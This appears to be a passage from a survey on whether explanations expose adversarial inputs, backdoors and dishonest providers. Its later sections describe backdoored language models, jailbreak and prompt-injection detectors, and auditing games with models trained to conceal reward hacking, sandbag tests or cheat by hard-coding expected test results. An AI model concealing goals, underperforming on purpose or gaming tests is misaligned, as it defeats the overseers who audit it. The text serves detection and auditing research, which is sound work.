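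Suppose that one input in 10,000 is altered, and that a detector catches 99% of altered inputs with false alarms on only 1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million inputs, 100 are altered, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. The published tests don't show this problem, because they use roughly equal numbers of ordinary and altered images. In a test with 1,000 of each, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms.

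The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be correct. A test with 1,000 ordinary images can't measure a rate that low, because a detector with that rate would usually raise no false alarms in the test.

The detector may still be useful as a first filter. An input it flags is about 98 times as likely to be altered as a random input, and a slower, more reliable check would need to examine only about 10,000 inputs instead of a million. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the resources the second check requires and how the wait affects users.

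### Attackers who know the defence

The example assumes that the detector keeps catching 99% of altered inputs once attackers know about it. AmI, a 2018 detector for face-recognition networks, shows how uncertain such figures can be. It finds the neurons that respond to features people recognise, such as eyes and noses, then strengthens those neurons and weakens the others. If the network now identifies a different person, AmI raises an alarm, on the assumption that the original answer depended on other features. Its designers reported that it caught between 85% and 98% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack.

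In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) found that the AmI detector caught none of his adversarial examples, even though his attack used no knowledge of the defence. He expects an adaptive attack to evade it far more efficiently. AmI's original test had shown only that certain attacks failed under certain conditions, and Carlini urges researchers to find out why an attack fails before they declare a defence effective. A useful evaluation has to include people who know how the detector works and try hard to defeat it, because real attackers can read the same publications.

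Ma and Ye (2025) reran AmI in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* and found other problems. With its default settings, it caught only 19% and 40% of the altered images in two tests for which its designers had reported 97% and 98%. Ma and Ye could reproduce the published figures by adjusting one setting, but most of the attacks needed a different value, which a defender can't choose without knowing which attack is coming. They also point out that the original test contained only adversarial examples, so it couldn't reveal false alarms.

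Ma and Ye then found a setting at which AmI caught three altered images that had evaded it at the default. They conclude that tuning can restore its detection rate, but their own table shows that the new setting also causes far more false alarms. AmI flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the network had classified correctly (92%), compared with 10 of 4,251 at the default. At the new setting, it would catch nearly every attack simply because it flags nearly every image.

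If an attacker can change a model's output while keeping the explanation normal, a detector that relies on the explanation has no sign of tampering to find. Bhusal and colleagues tested their detector, PASA, against attackers who knew about it. They report that it still performed competitively, and that attackers needed more computation because they had to control both the prediction and the attribution. This is much better evidence than a test with standard attacks, although an outside team might find a better attack than the designers did.

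### Robust models and readable gradients

Developers can train the model to be less sensitive to altered inputs instead of trying to detect them. This may also make its explanations easier to read, because simple saliency maps and many attacks both use the gradient. If the gradient is large at many irrelevant pixels, the saliency map looks like noise, and an attacker can change the output a lot by changing many pixels slightly.

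Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore penalised large gradients during training:

$$\min_\theta \; H(y,\hat y) + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\rVert_2^2$$

*H* is the usual training loss, which measures how far the predictions *ŷ* are from the correct labels *y*, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network. The second term is large when small changes in the input *x* would change the loss a lot, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. On three datasets of digit and letter images, the resulting networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks better than undefended networks did, but they remained vulnerable to attackers with access to the network itself. Training also took about twice as long.

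The saliency maps of these networks looked smoother and made more intuitive sense to the researchers. Smoothing the map of an ordinary network would also make it more plausible, but less faithful. Ross and Doshi-Velez warn against this because it may hide the network's sensitivity to background pixels.

Eleven people also looked at adversarial examples and said which digits a reasonable classifier might see. For handwritten digits, they found the network's mistake reasonable in 41.8% of cases if it had been trained with the penalty, and in 26.0% if it hadn't. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were 81.5% and 63.3%. An attack often had to make the picture really look like another digit to fool the penalised network. The study was a small pilot, and the differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

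Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain why robustness and readable maps might go together. Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The gradient is simply the list of weights *z*. The smallest change to picture *x* that reverses the decision has length

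$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\lVert z\rVert} = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\delta|$$

where δ is the angle between the picture and the weights. Take a picture of two pixels with values 3 and 4, so that its length is 5. If the weights are 1 and 0, the saliency map shows only the first pixel, and a change of length 3 reverses the decision. If the weights are 3 and 4, the map looks exactly like the picture, and the attacker needs a change of length 5, the largest possible value. For this classifier, being robust and having a saliency map that resembles the picture are the same thing.

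Neural networks are not linear, so Etmann and colleagues checked whether the relationship held for networks trained with different strengths of the gradient penalty. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks that were more robust on average also had maps that looked more like the pictures. But within a single network, they saw no correlation between how robust the decision about a picture was and how closely the map resembled that picture. A clear map therefore doesn't show that the network's decision about that picture is hard to overturn.

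### Patterns that people cannot see

The hope of spotting tampering in an explanation rests on the idea that the network's evidence for the wrong answer is in some way spurious. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it is often real evidence that people can't see. They consider a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and define a feature *f* as any number computed from the image. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted alteration δ:

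$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a faint texture averages +0.1 in pictures of cats and −0.1 in pictures of dogs, and an invisible alteration can shift it by 0.3 in either direction. The texture helps tell the animals apart in unaltered pictures, but the worst alteration changes its average to −0.2 for cats and +0.2 for dogs, so it indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using the texture, because it improves accuracy on unaltered pictures.

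To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training pictures so that a network classified each one as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the pictures with those classes. A person would think the new pictures were mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

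The new network could hardly have learned this from the visible contents of the pictures, which had almost no connection with the labels. In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible contents would have misclassified ordinary pictures. The trained network still classified 43.7% of them correctly. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in genuine pictures of each class.

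This makes it hard to find tampering by reading explanations. If an altered image of a car contains real evidence for "cat" that people can't see, a faithful attribution will give weight to that evidence, just as it does for a genuine cat, so a person can't tell that anything is wrong. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people while models rely on such patterns, and that any fix has to start with training. Software might still detect an unusual combination of patterns, as Fidel and colleagues hoped.

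Not every adversarial example has to work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work constructed examples that didn't exploit these patterns, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

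Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. For example, three concepts can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Moving one unit along one direction then lowers the reading for each of the other two by half a unit. In a large network, an attacker might combine many such side effects to change the network's answer.

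Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in toy networks changed their robustness, and that training them to be robust changed their superposition. Robust training had a similar effect in ResNet18, a standard image network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the most effective alterations in artificial settings from how the concepts overlapped. They also found that networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why one adversarial example can fool several networks. Most of this evidence comes from small or artificial models, and Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a complement to explanations based on the data. If superposition is a major cause of adversarial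 examples, some altered images contain no hidden evidence for the wrong class, and tools that examine a network's inner features may have a better chance of exposing them.

### Manipulated prompts

With language models, attackers usually manipulate the input text. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer the model was trained not to give. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads while doing a task for a user, such as an email or a web page. Recent detectors look for signs of both in the model's internal activity, but most output only a score, not reasons a person could check.

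*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts produce consistent internal signals in several families of models, and that intervening on these signals can often stop the jailbreak. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) measures how uncertain each intermediate layer's next-word prediction is, based on how evenly it spreads probability over the possible words. It uses changes in this uncertainty over the course of the prompt as a warning sign, which requires no extra training. The method is designed to detect attempted jailbreaks, not to predict whether the model will comply.

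A common tool for detecting prompt injections is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Running it takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, so it can screen every document and pass only suspicious ones to a slower check. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs such probes in many of its products, and that probes for long conversations have reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 in tests.

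The same paper shows why these figures can mislead. In the usual training data, conversations with an injection also differ from harmless ones in position, length or formatting, and a probe can learn those differences instead, much as the wolf classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers tested probes on six open models, using clean counterparts of the attacked conversations and harmless text that resembled an injection. Probes trained in the usual way flagged most of the harmless cases. Since most documents that a model reads are harmless, a filter like this could send too many false alarms to the slower check whose workload it was meant to reduce.

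Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of reading internal signals in two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Methods trained to recognise injections or related concepts were generally better at separating failed injections from harmless prompts. Methods that measured effects on the model, such as whether the injection diverted its attention, were better at detecting successful injections. A company might prefer the first kind to find out who is attacking it, but would need the second to stop the attacks that work. Performance also depended strongly on the template used to format the prompt, so a company that changes its template would have to retest its detector.

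## Can explanations expose behaviour planted in a model during training?

A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. A company that gets a model from an outside supplier may therefore want help recognising inputs that contain a trigger while the model is running. It may also want to find out beforehand whether the model has hidden behaviour, when nobody has an example of the trigger. Recognising a triggered input is easier, because the trigger is present in the input and is changing the output.

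### Small triggers in pictures

A sticker that makes a network misread stop signs is small, yet it has the same effect on almost any picture. Few ordinary objects combine these properties. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, use this to detect triggers:

1. Compute a heat map for the class that the network has chosen, and keep the area that scores above 15% of the maximum.
2. Compute heat maps for other classes that parts of the picture suggest, and remove the areas that overlap. In a photograph of a face with a trigger in the corner, this removes the face and leaves the trigger.
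3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 ordinary pictures, and count how often the network switches to the class it gave the original picture.
4. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the same pictures, and record how confident the network remains.

The noise is a control, because a large region can change the network's answer just by covering the object in the picture. If the network stays confident under the noise but switches its answer under the region, the region's content must have caused the switch. The detector learns from ordinary pictures which combinations of the two measurements are normal, so it needs no examples of attacks.

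On a face recognition network with a planted trigger, the detector caught 365 of the 368 pictures in which the trigger worked and flagged one of 400 ordinary pictures. It did worse on a road sign network that Gu and colleagues had backdoored with a yellow flower as the trigger, where it caught 114 of 134 triggered pictures and flagged 19 of 145 ordinary stop signs. That false alarm rate, about one in eight, would be too high for a self-driving car. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to this network's coarser heat maps, which include parts of the picture unrelated to the trigger. In their own tests, the detector also withstood attackers who knew how it worked, because changes that made a trigger less prominent on the heat map also made it less effective.

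The heat map is used only to find a suspect region, and the evidence comes from the pasting experiment. This approach relies on the designers' assumption that the trigger is small, stays in one place and works on many pictures, so it does not cover a faint pattern spread over the whole picture.

### Reasons that lose touch with the text

Language models that sort texts, such as comments awaiting a moderator, can return a short reason with each label. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually trains the model to give a certain label and ignores the reasons. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, therefore check whether the reason still has anything to do with the text. They ask the model for a label and a one-sentence summary *r*, then measure how far the summary has drifted from the input *x*:

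$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{lex}}(x,r),\; G_{\text{tfidf}}(x,r)\}$$

*G*<sub>lex</sub> is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. *G*<sub>tfidf</sub> is the summary's similarity to the closest clause of the input, scored from 0 to 1 with rare words weighted more heavily.

Suppose a film review says that the plot drags and the jokes fall flat. If the model labels it negative and summarises it as "The plot drags and the jokes are weak", three of the summary's four content words come from the review, so the drift is at most 0.25. If a trigger elsewhere in the review makes the model label it positive and write "A charming, heartfelt film", the summary shares no content words with the review, so the drift is 1.

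The detector raises an alarm when the drift exceeds a threshold. Liu and Zou set the threshold for each label from 256 clean texts, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. The defender doesn't need an example of the trigger or access to the network's internals.

They tested the detector on backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The five tasks covered film reviews (two datasets), question types, toxic comments and news topics. The four trigger types ranged from a meaningless rare word to a natural-sounding sentence. Without a detector, the models gave at least 98.7% of triggered texts the label the attacker wanted.

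In 37 of the 40 combinations of model, task and trigger, fewer than 2% of triggered texts received the attacker's label without setting off the alarm. The three exceptions all involved Qwen and news topics. In the worst of them, which used natural-sounding sentences as triggers, 50.3% of triggered texts received the attacker's label undetected, compared with 1.0% for Mistral on the same task and trigger type. The false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7% in any combination.

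Other detectors did much worse. ONION, which looks for words that make a text less natural, missed more than half of the attacks on Qwen in 15 of 20 combinations, even when allowed 5% false alarms. A detector that looks for contradictions between the model's reasoning and its answer missed more than 90% in 16 of the 20. Its scores often tied, so the cutoff flagged few texts of any kind, but its AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, also never exceeded 0.79 on Qwen. The backdoored model probably writes a reason that suits the wrong label, so its reasoning and answer agree even though they aren't linked to the text.

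The drift measure works because a triggered model's reasons are unfaithful in a way that simple software can detect. It is less effective if the attacker has also manipulated the reasons. When Liu and Zou tested such attacks on Qwen's news classifier, between 69% and 92% went undetected at a false alarm rate of 10%. A slower procedure, which also checks whether the model gives the same label when shown only the evidence it quoted, reduced this to between 46% and 63%. They recommend sending flagged texts to a human reviewer rather than blocking them automatically.

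### Searching without a trigger

An auditor who receives a finished model may have no triggered input to examine. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a closely related problem, reliance on spurious signals, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is a feature of the training data that appears with one class but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on its patients' X-rays. A network that has learned to rely on the tag reacts to it much as a backdoored network reacts to a trigger.

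The researchers added such signals deliberately, so they would know what was wrong with each model. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with three signals: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background. They classed a model as faulty if adding the signal to pictures from other classes changed its answer to the class associated with that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

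They tested three types of explanation. The first was heat maps from four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. The second was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. The third was influence functions, which rank the training pictures by their effect on a particular prediction.

To compare heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity on which identical maps score 1. They regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four attribution methods when the signal was a hospital tag.

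| Pictures | Faulty model's map of a tagged picture, compared with a map of the tag alone | Sound model's map of a tagged picture, compared with a map of the tag alone | Faulty model's map of an untagged picture, compared with the sound model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.35–0.75 |
| Knees | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.39–0.64 |

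The heat maps highlighted the tag whether a faulty model relied on it or a sound model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the two models' maps differed only slightly, so a bright patch over the tag is poor evidence of a fault. For the blurred background, the similarity between a faulty model's map and the correct one was only 0.13 to 0.35, so the maps failed even when the researchers knew what to look for.

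An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged pictures, and would then have to notice something odd in their heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no such warning, but their results only partly support this. The two models' maps were fairly similar for one attribution method (0.64 to 0.75) but only weakly similar for the other three (0.32 to 0.42), so the fault did change the maps. However, an auditor usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and a map that looks different doesn't identify the fault. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown signals.

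TCAV and influence functions also depended on what the auditor already suspected. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the bones of the hand, TCAV's results looked alike for faulty and sound models. Influence functions linked a tagged picture to tagged training pictures, but an auditor must first think to examine a tagged picture.

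Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend dog breed classifiers for use. Only some participants were warned that a model might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives their median ratings of faulty models, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
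| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty models. Without a warning, heat maps or TCAV still made participants somewhat doubtful of the faulty models, which they rated 3, compared with 4 for sound models. Influence functions lowered the rating of sound models to 3 as well. The students in the wolf and husky experiment found the fault more easily, but the pictures they saw contained the snow.

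### Auditing games

A language model can have planted behaviour that doesn't depend on a particular mark in the input, such as a bias that affects its answers on one subject. Researchers use auditing games to test ways of finding such behaviour. In these games, some people train a model to hide something, and others investigate the model without knowing what it hides.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to pursue and conceal an aim of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. Three of four teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), so people can find a hidden aim without knowing in advance what it is. But this result doesn't show how much interpretability helped beyond questioning the model or studying its training data.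 The same people also can't repeat the exercise with different tools, because they now know the answer.

The game didn't include harmless models either, so it couldn't measure false accusations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave investigators five models. Two concealed their abilities in tests, and the other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators classified only one model correctly and accused all three harmless ones. Linear probes for deception worked better than questioning, but the harmless habits set off false alarms. When the investigators could also retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than they would average by tossing a coin.

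### Tools that look inside the model

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another was to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

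The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and did not use the model's internals. With this tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings for a text, and the agent read how the model under investigation continued them. The technique gave no improvement when the agent had to write the openings itself.

Tools that use the network's internals helped mainly with one group of models that was comparatively easy to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points for the models trained most strongly against confessing. A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the model often confessed to faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

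Internal tools sometimes gave the agent the right idea. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and with chat alone the agent found this in only one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features related to regulation and criticism of government, but in 15 with varied prompts from a second model. Another model had a hidden habit of cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is hard to think of the right hypothesis, though easy to check whether evidence fits one.

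Allowing ten guesses made the test lenient, and the agent was not penalised for false accusations because every model had a hidden behaviour. A more capable agent might also make better use of the internal tools. Still, the same agent used all the tools, and the comparison provides no reason to prefer the internal ones in general.

### What a tool adds to asking the model

An internal tool can also appear useful when an auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put a limit on what a tool can add:

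$$0 \le \text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Acc is the best possible accuracy in predicting the model's decision *Y* on a new case *X*. The auditor already has some earlier decisions *D* and the model's own explanation *V*, and the tool adds its output *W*. *I* is the information that *W* carries about *Y* beyond what the auditor already knows, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, if the tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If *V* already describes the model's whole rule truthfully, *I* is zero and no tool can improve accuracy.

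To see what real tools add, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. In one scenario, the model received ten facts about a car and used between one and four of them to decide whether to buy it. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to cite irrelevant facts, and a third received no training in explanation. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without one extra kind of information, and predicted that model's decisions in 90 new cases. The table shows the agent's average accuracy.

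| Extra information | Truthful models | Models without explanation training | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradient-based attribution (relevance patching) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it was truthful. When it was not, only gradient-based attributions helped consistently. Circuit tracing, which maps how features inside the network affect one another, did not.

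To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that each tool gave to the facts about a car. With relevance patching, 56% of the variation in the scores depended on whether the model's rule used the fact. With the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, this share was 2%, and 47% depended on which fact it was. The logit lens could show that the network represented the car's colour, but little about whether the colour affected the decision. Even the successful attributions benefited from a complete list of ten candidate facts, which an auditor of a real language model does not have.

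### Confirming a suspicion

In most of these experiments, explanations were better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. An auditor who suspects something specific can test for it alone, while an auditor with no suspicion has to recognise the pattern that matters among a vast number inside the network, nearly all of them harmless. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) applies the first approach to bias. The auditor names a concept and tests how sensitive the model's predictions are to it inside the network. The method often indicates substantial bias where ordinary tests of inputs and outputs show little, and varying the inputs in a different way confirmed that the risk was real.

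Even when an auditor already suspects a cause, a tool that only describes the network's activity is not enough to confirm it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would make a large difference to the behaviour. Three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For one tool, which describes activations in plain language, the descriptions included a causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did affect the behaviour.

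Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that alter the prompt or the activations, because using them could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. An auditor with access to the model can run the experiment. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. The researchers suspected that the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

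## Can an explanation be trusted when it comes from the party being checked?

A bank that refuses a loan usually owns the model, chooses the explanation method and sends the explanation to the applicant. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, point out that the bank has a reason to send an explanation that nobody can contest, because an accurate one could help the applicant prove discrimination in court. Banks also keep their models secret to protect intellectual property, so outsiders can't compare the explanation with the model.

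In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave that name to promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Published work shows that a dishonest provider can make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent. The irrelevant details that misled people in the bar exam experiment were accurate, whereas a fairwashed explanation may misdescribe the model itself, so reading it more carefully does not protect people.

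### Two letters that cannot both be right

Outsiders can sometimes catch a false explanation by comparing the explanations given to different people. Suppose a bank refuses Anna, who earns £28,000 and has been in her job for two years, and tells her that it refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000. It accepts Ben, who earns £45,000 and has been in his job for 12 years, and tells him that it accepts everyone with more than ten years in the same job. At least one explanation must be false, because the two rules give opposite decisions for someone who earns less than £30,000 and has been in the same job for more than ten years.

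Each explanation is true of the person who received it. But under these two rules, the bank would have to both refuse and accept an applicant who earns £25,000 and has been in her job for 12 years. Anna and Ben can therefore tell, without seeing the model, that at least one of the letters is wrong about some applicants.

They can do so only because each letter's claim applies to many people. If Anna's letter covered only applicants who earn between £27,900 and £28,100 and have been in their jobs for two years, it wouldn't conflict with Ben's, and very few other applicants could test it.

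### How many cases an auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data this kind of checking takes. They treat an explanation of a case *x* as a region *R<sub>x</sub>* of similar cases, together with a simple rule *g<sub>x</sub>* that should match the model *f* inside that region. The error of the explanation is the share of cases in the region for which the rule gives the wrong answer:

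$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\,\bigr]$$

For Anna's original letter, the error is the share of applicants earning less than £30,000 whom the bank accepts. The auditor decides how much error is acceptable, say 10%, and tries to estimate how many of the bank's explanations have a larger error.

The auditor sees a random sample of applicants, along with the bank's decision and explanation for each one. She can't look inside the model or choose the cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider this realistic because companies try to disclose as little as possible. A charity that collected letters from volunteers would be in a slightly worse position, since volunteers are not a random sample.

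To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region. Let λ be the share of the population covered by the smallest region. If λ is one in a thousand, she needs a sample of about 50,000 to find 50 applicants in that region. She might hope to manage with fewer by combining weak evidence about many explanations, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this doesn't work in general. They construct models for which a handful of cases from each region gives no information at all about whether the explanations are accurate. Whatever method the auditor uses, there are a model and a set of explanations for which her estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases *n* is no more than

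$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

Here ε is the margin of error she allows in her estimate, and *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> are constants. When ε is small, the number of cases she needs is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so explanations that cover a tenth as many people take about ten times as much data to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ. It splits the sample in two and tests the explanations from one half against the decisions in the other.

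The region an explanation covers can be extremely small. In one constructed example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Any explanation that fits a weighted sum around a case on the outer sphere either is wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the population, where *d* is the number of features. This limit is one case in nine with three features, and less than one in a billion with 20, the number in a widely used set of German credit records.

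Real loan data may not behave like this, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure the regions for any real lender. They accept that some methods give checkable explanations for tables with few features, and they expect the worst problems with images, where a heat map may fit only one picture. Their claim that groups of users can never audit explanations is therefore too strong for a simple scorecard, though it is plausible for a model with hundreds of inputs. Their theory doesn't cover SHAP values, because it is unclear what region or rule they correspond to. SHAP values are no easier to check, however, since a letter saying that income contributed −25 points makes no direct prediction about anyone else.

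Passing such an audit would not show that the bank is fair. In the segregated city, the explanation "we refuse applicants from the south" has an error of zero, and it doesn't mention ethnicity.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that explanations need an outside auditor with more access, perhaps to the whole model or its training data, and they leave the details to future research. Even permission to submit invented applications would help a lot. If an explanation is wrong for 10% of the cases in its region, an auditor who tests 50 random cases from that region will find at least one error 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>), however small the region is. The auditor would still have to invent realistic applicants and trust that the bank was answering with the same model it uses for real applicants.

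### Proving where an explanation came from

Cryptography can supply that trust without exposing the model. The system that Yadav and colleagues designed works as follows:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the numbers inside its model without revealing them. If it later uses a different model, the string no longer matches.
2. An applicant submits her data with a random number. The bank combines this with a random number that it has already committed to, and uses the result to generate the altered copies of her case that LIME requires. Neither side can therefore pick convenient copies.
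3. The bank returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the committed model produced the decision and that the bank computed the explanation correctly from it, but reveals nothing else about the model.
4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

Proofs of this kind are usually slow to produce. Yadav and colleagues saved time by proving that LIME's weighted sum is close to the best possible fit, which is easier than proving every step of the calculation that found it. The bank's server then needed at most about 1.5 minutes per explanation, and the applicant's check took about 0.12 seconds.

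These figures are for neural networks with two layers of 16 units, tested on census and credit data. A bank could run a small scoring model this way, but the experiment provides little evidence about language models, which are many millions of times larger. Ordinary LIME is also uninformative about an applicant who is far from the borderline, because all the altered copies of her case get the same decision. A version that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes to prove, compared with 1.17 minutes for ordinary LIME.

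The proof shows only that the bank followed the agreed procedure. LIME may still describe the model badly, and a bank whose model relies on postcode can still produce a valid proof of its explanations. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a corrupted model that makes biased decisions but yields harmless-looking explanations would pass. To rule that out, the bank would also have to prove how it trained the model. The commitment may be more useful than the proof of the explanation, because it would let an auditor confirm that the model she tested is the one deciding real applications.

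### Letting the auditor in

An auditor with direct access to the model doesn't need the bank's explanations, since she can test the model or compute her own. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs she chooses | Change a name or postcode and compare the decisions |
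| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or activations | Search for faults more efficiently |
| White-box | The whole model, including the ability to retrain it | Compute her own attributions, edit activations, look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a developer's decision |

An auditor with black-box access can choose which cases to test, unlike the auditor in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's theory. Casper and colleagues still think this access is too little, because the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without repairing the fault. They also warn that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased.

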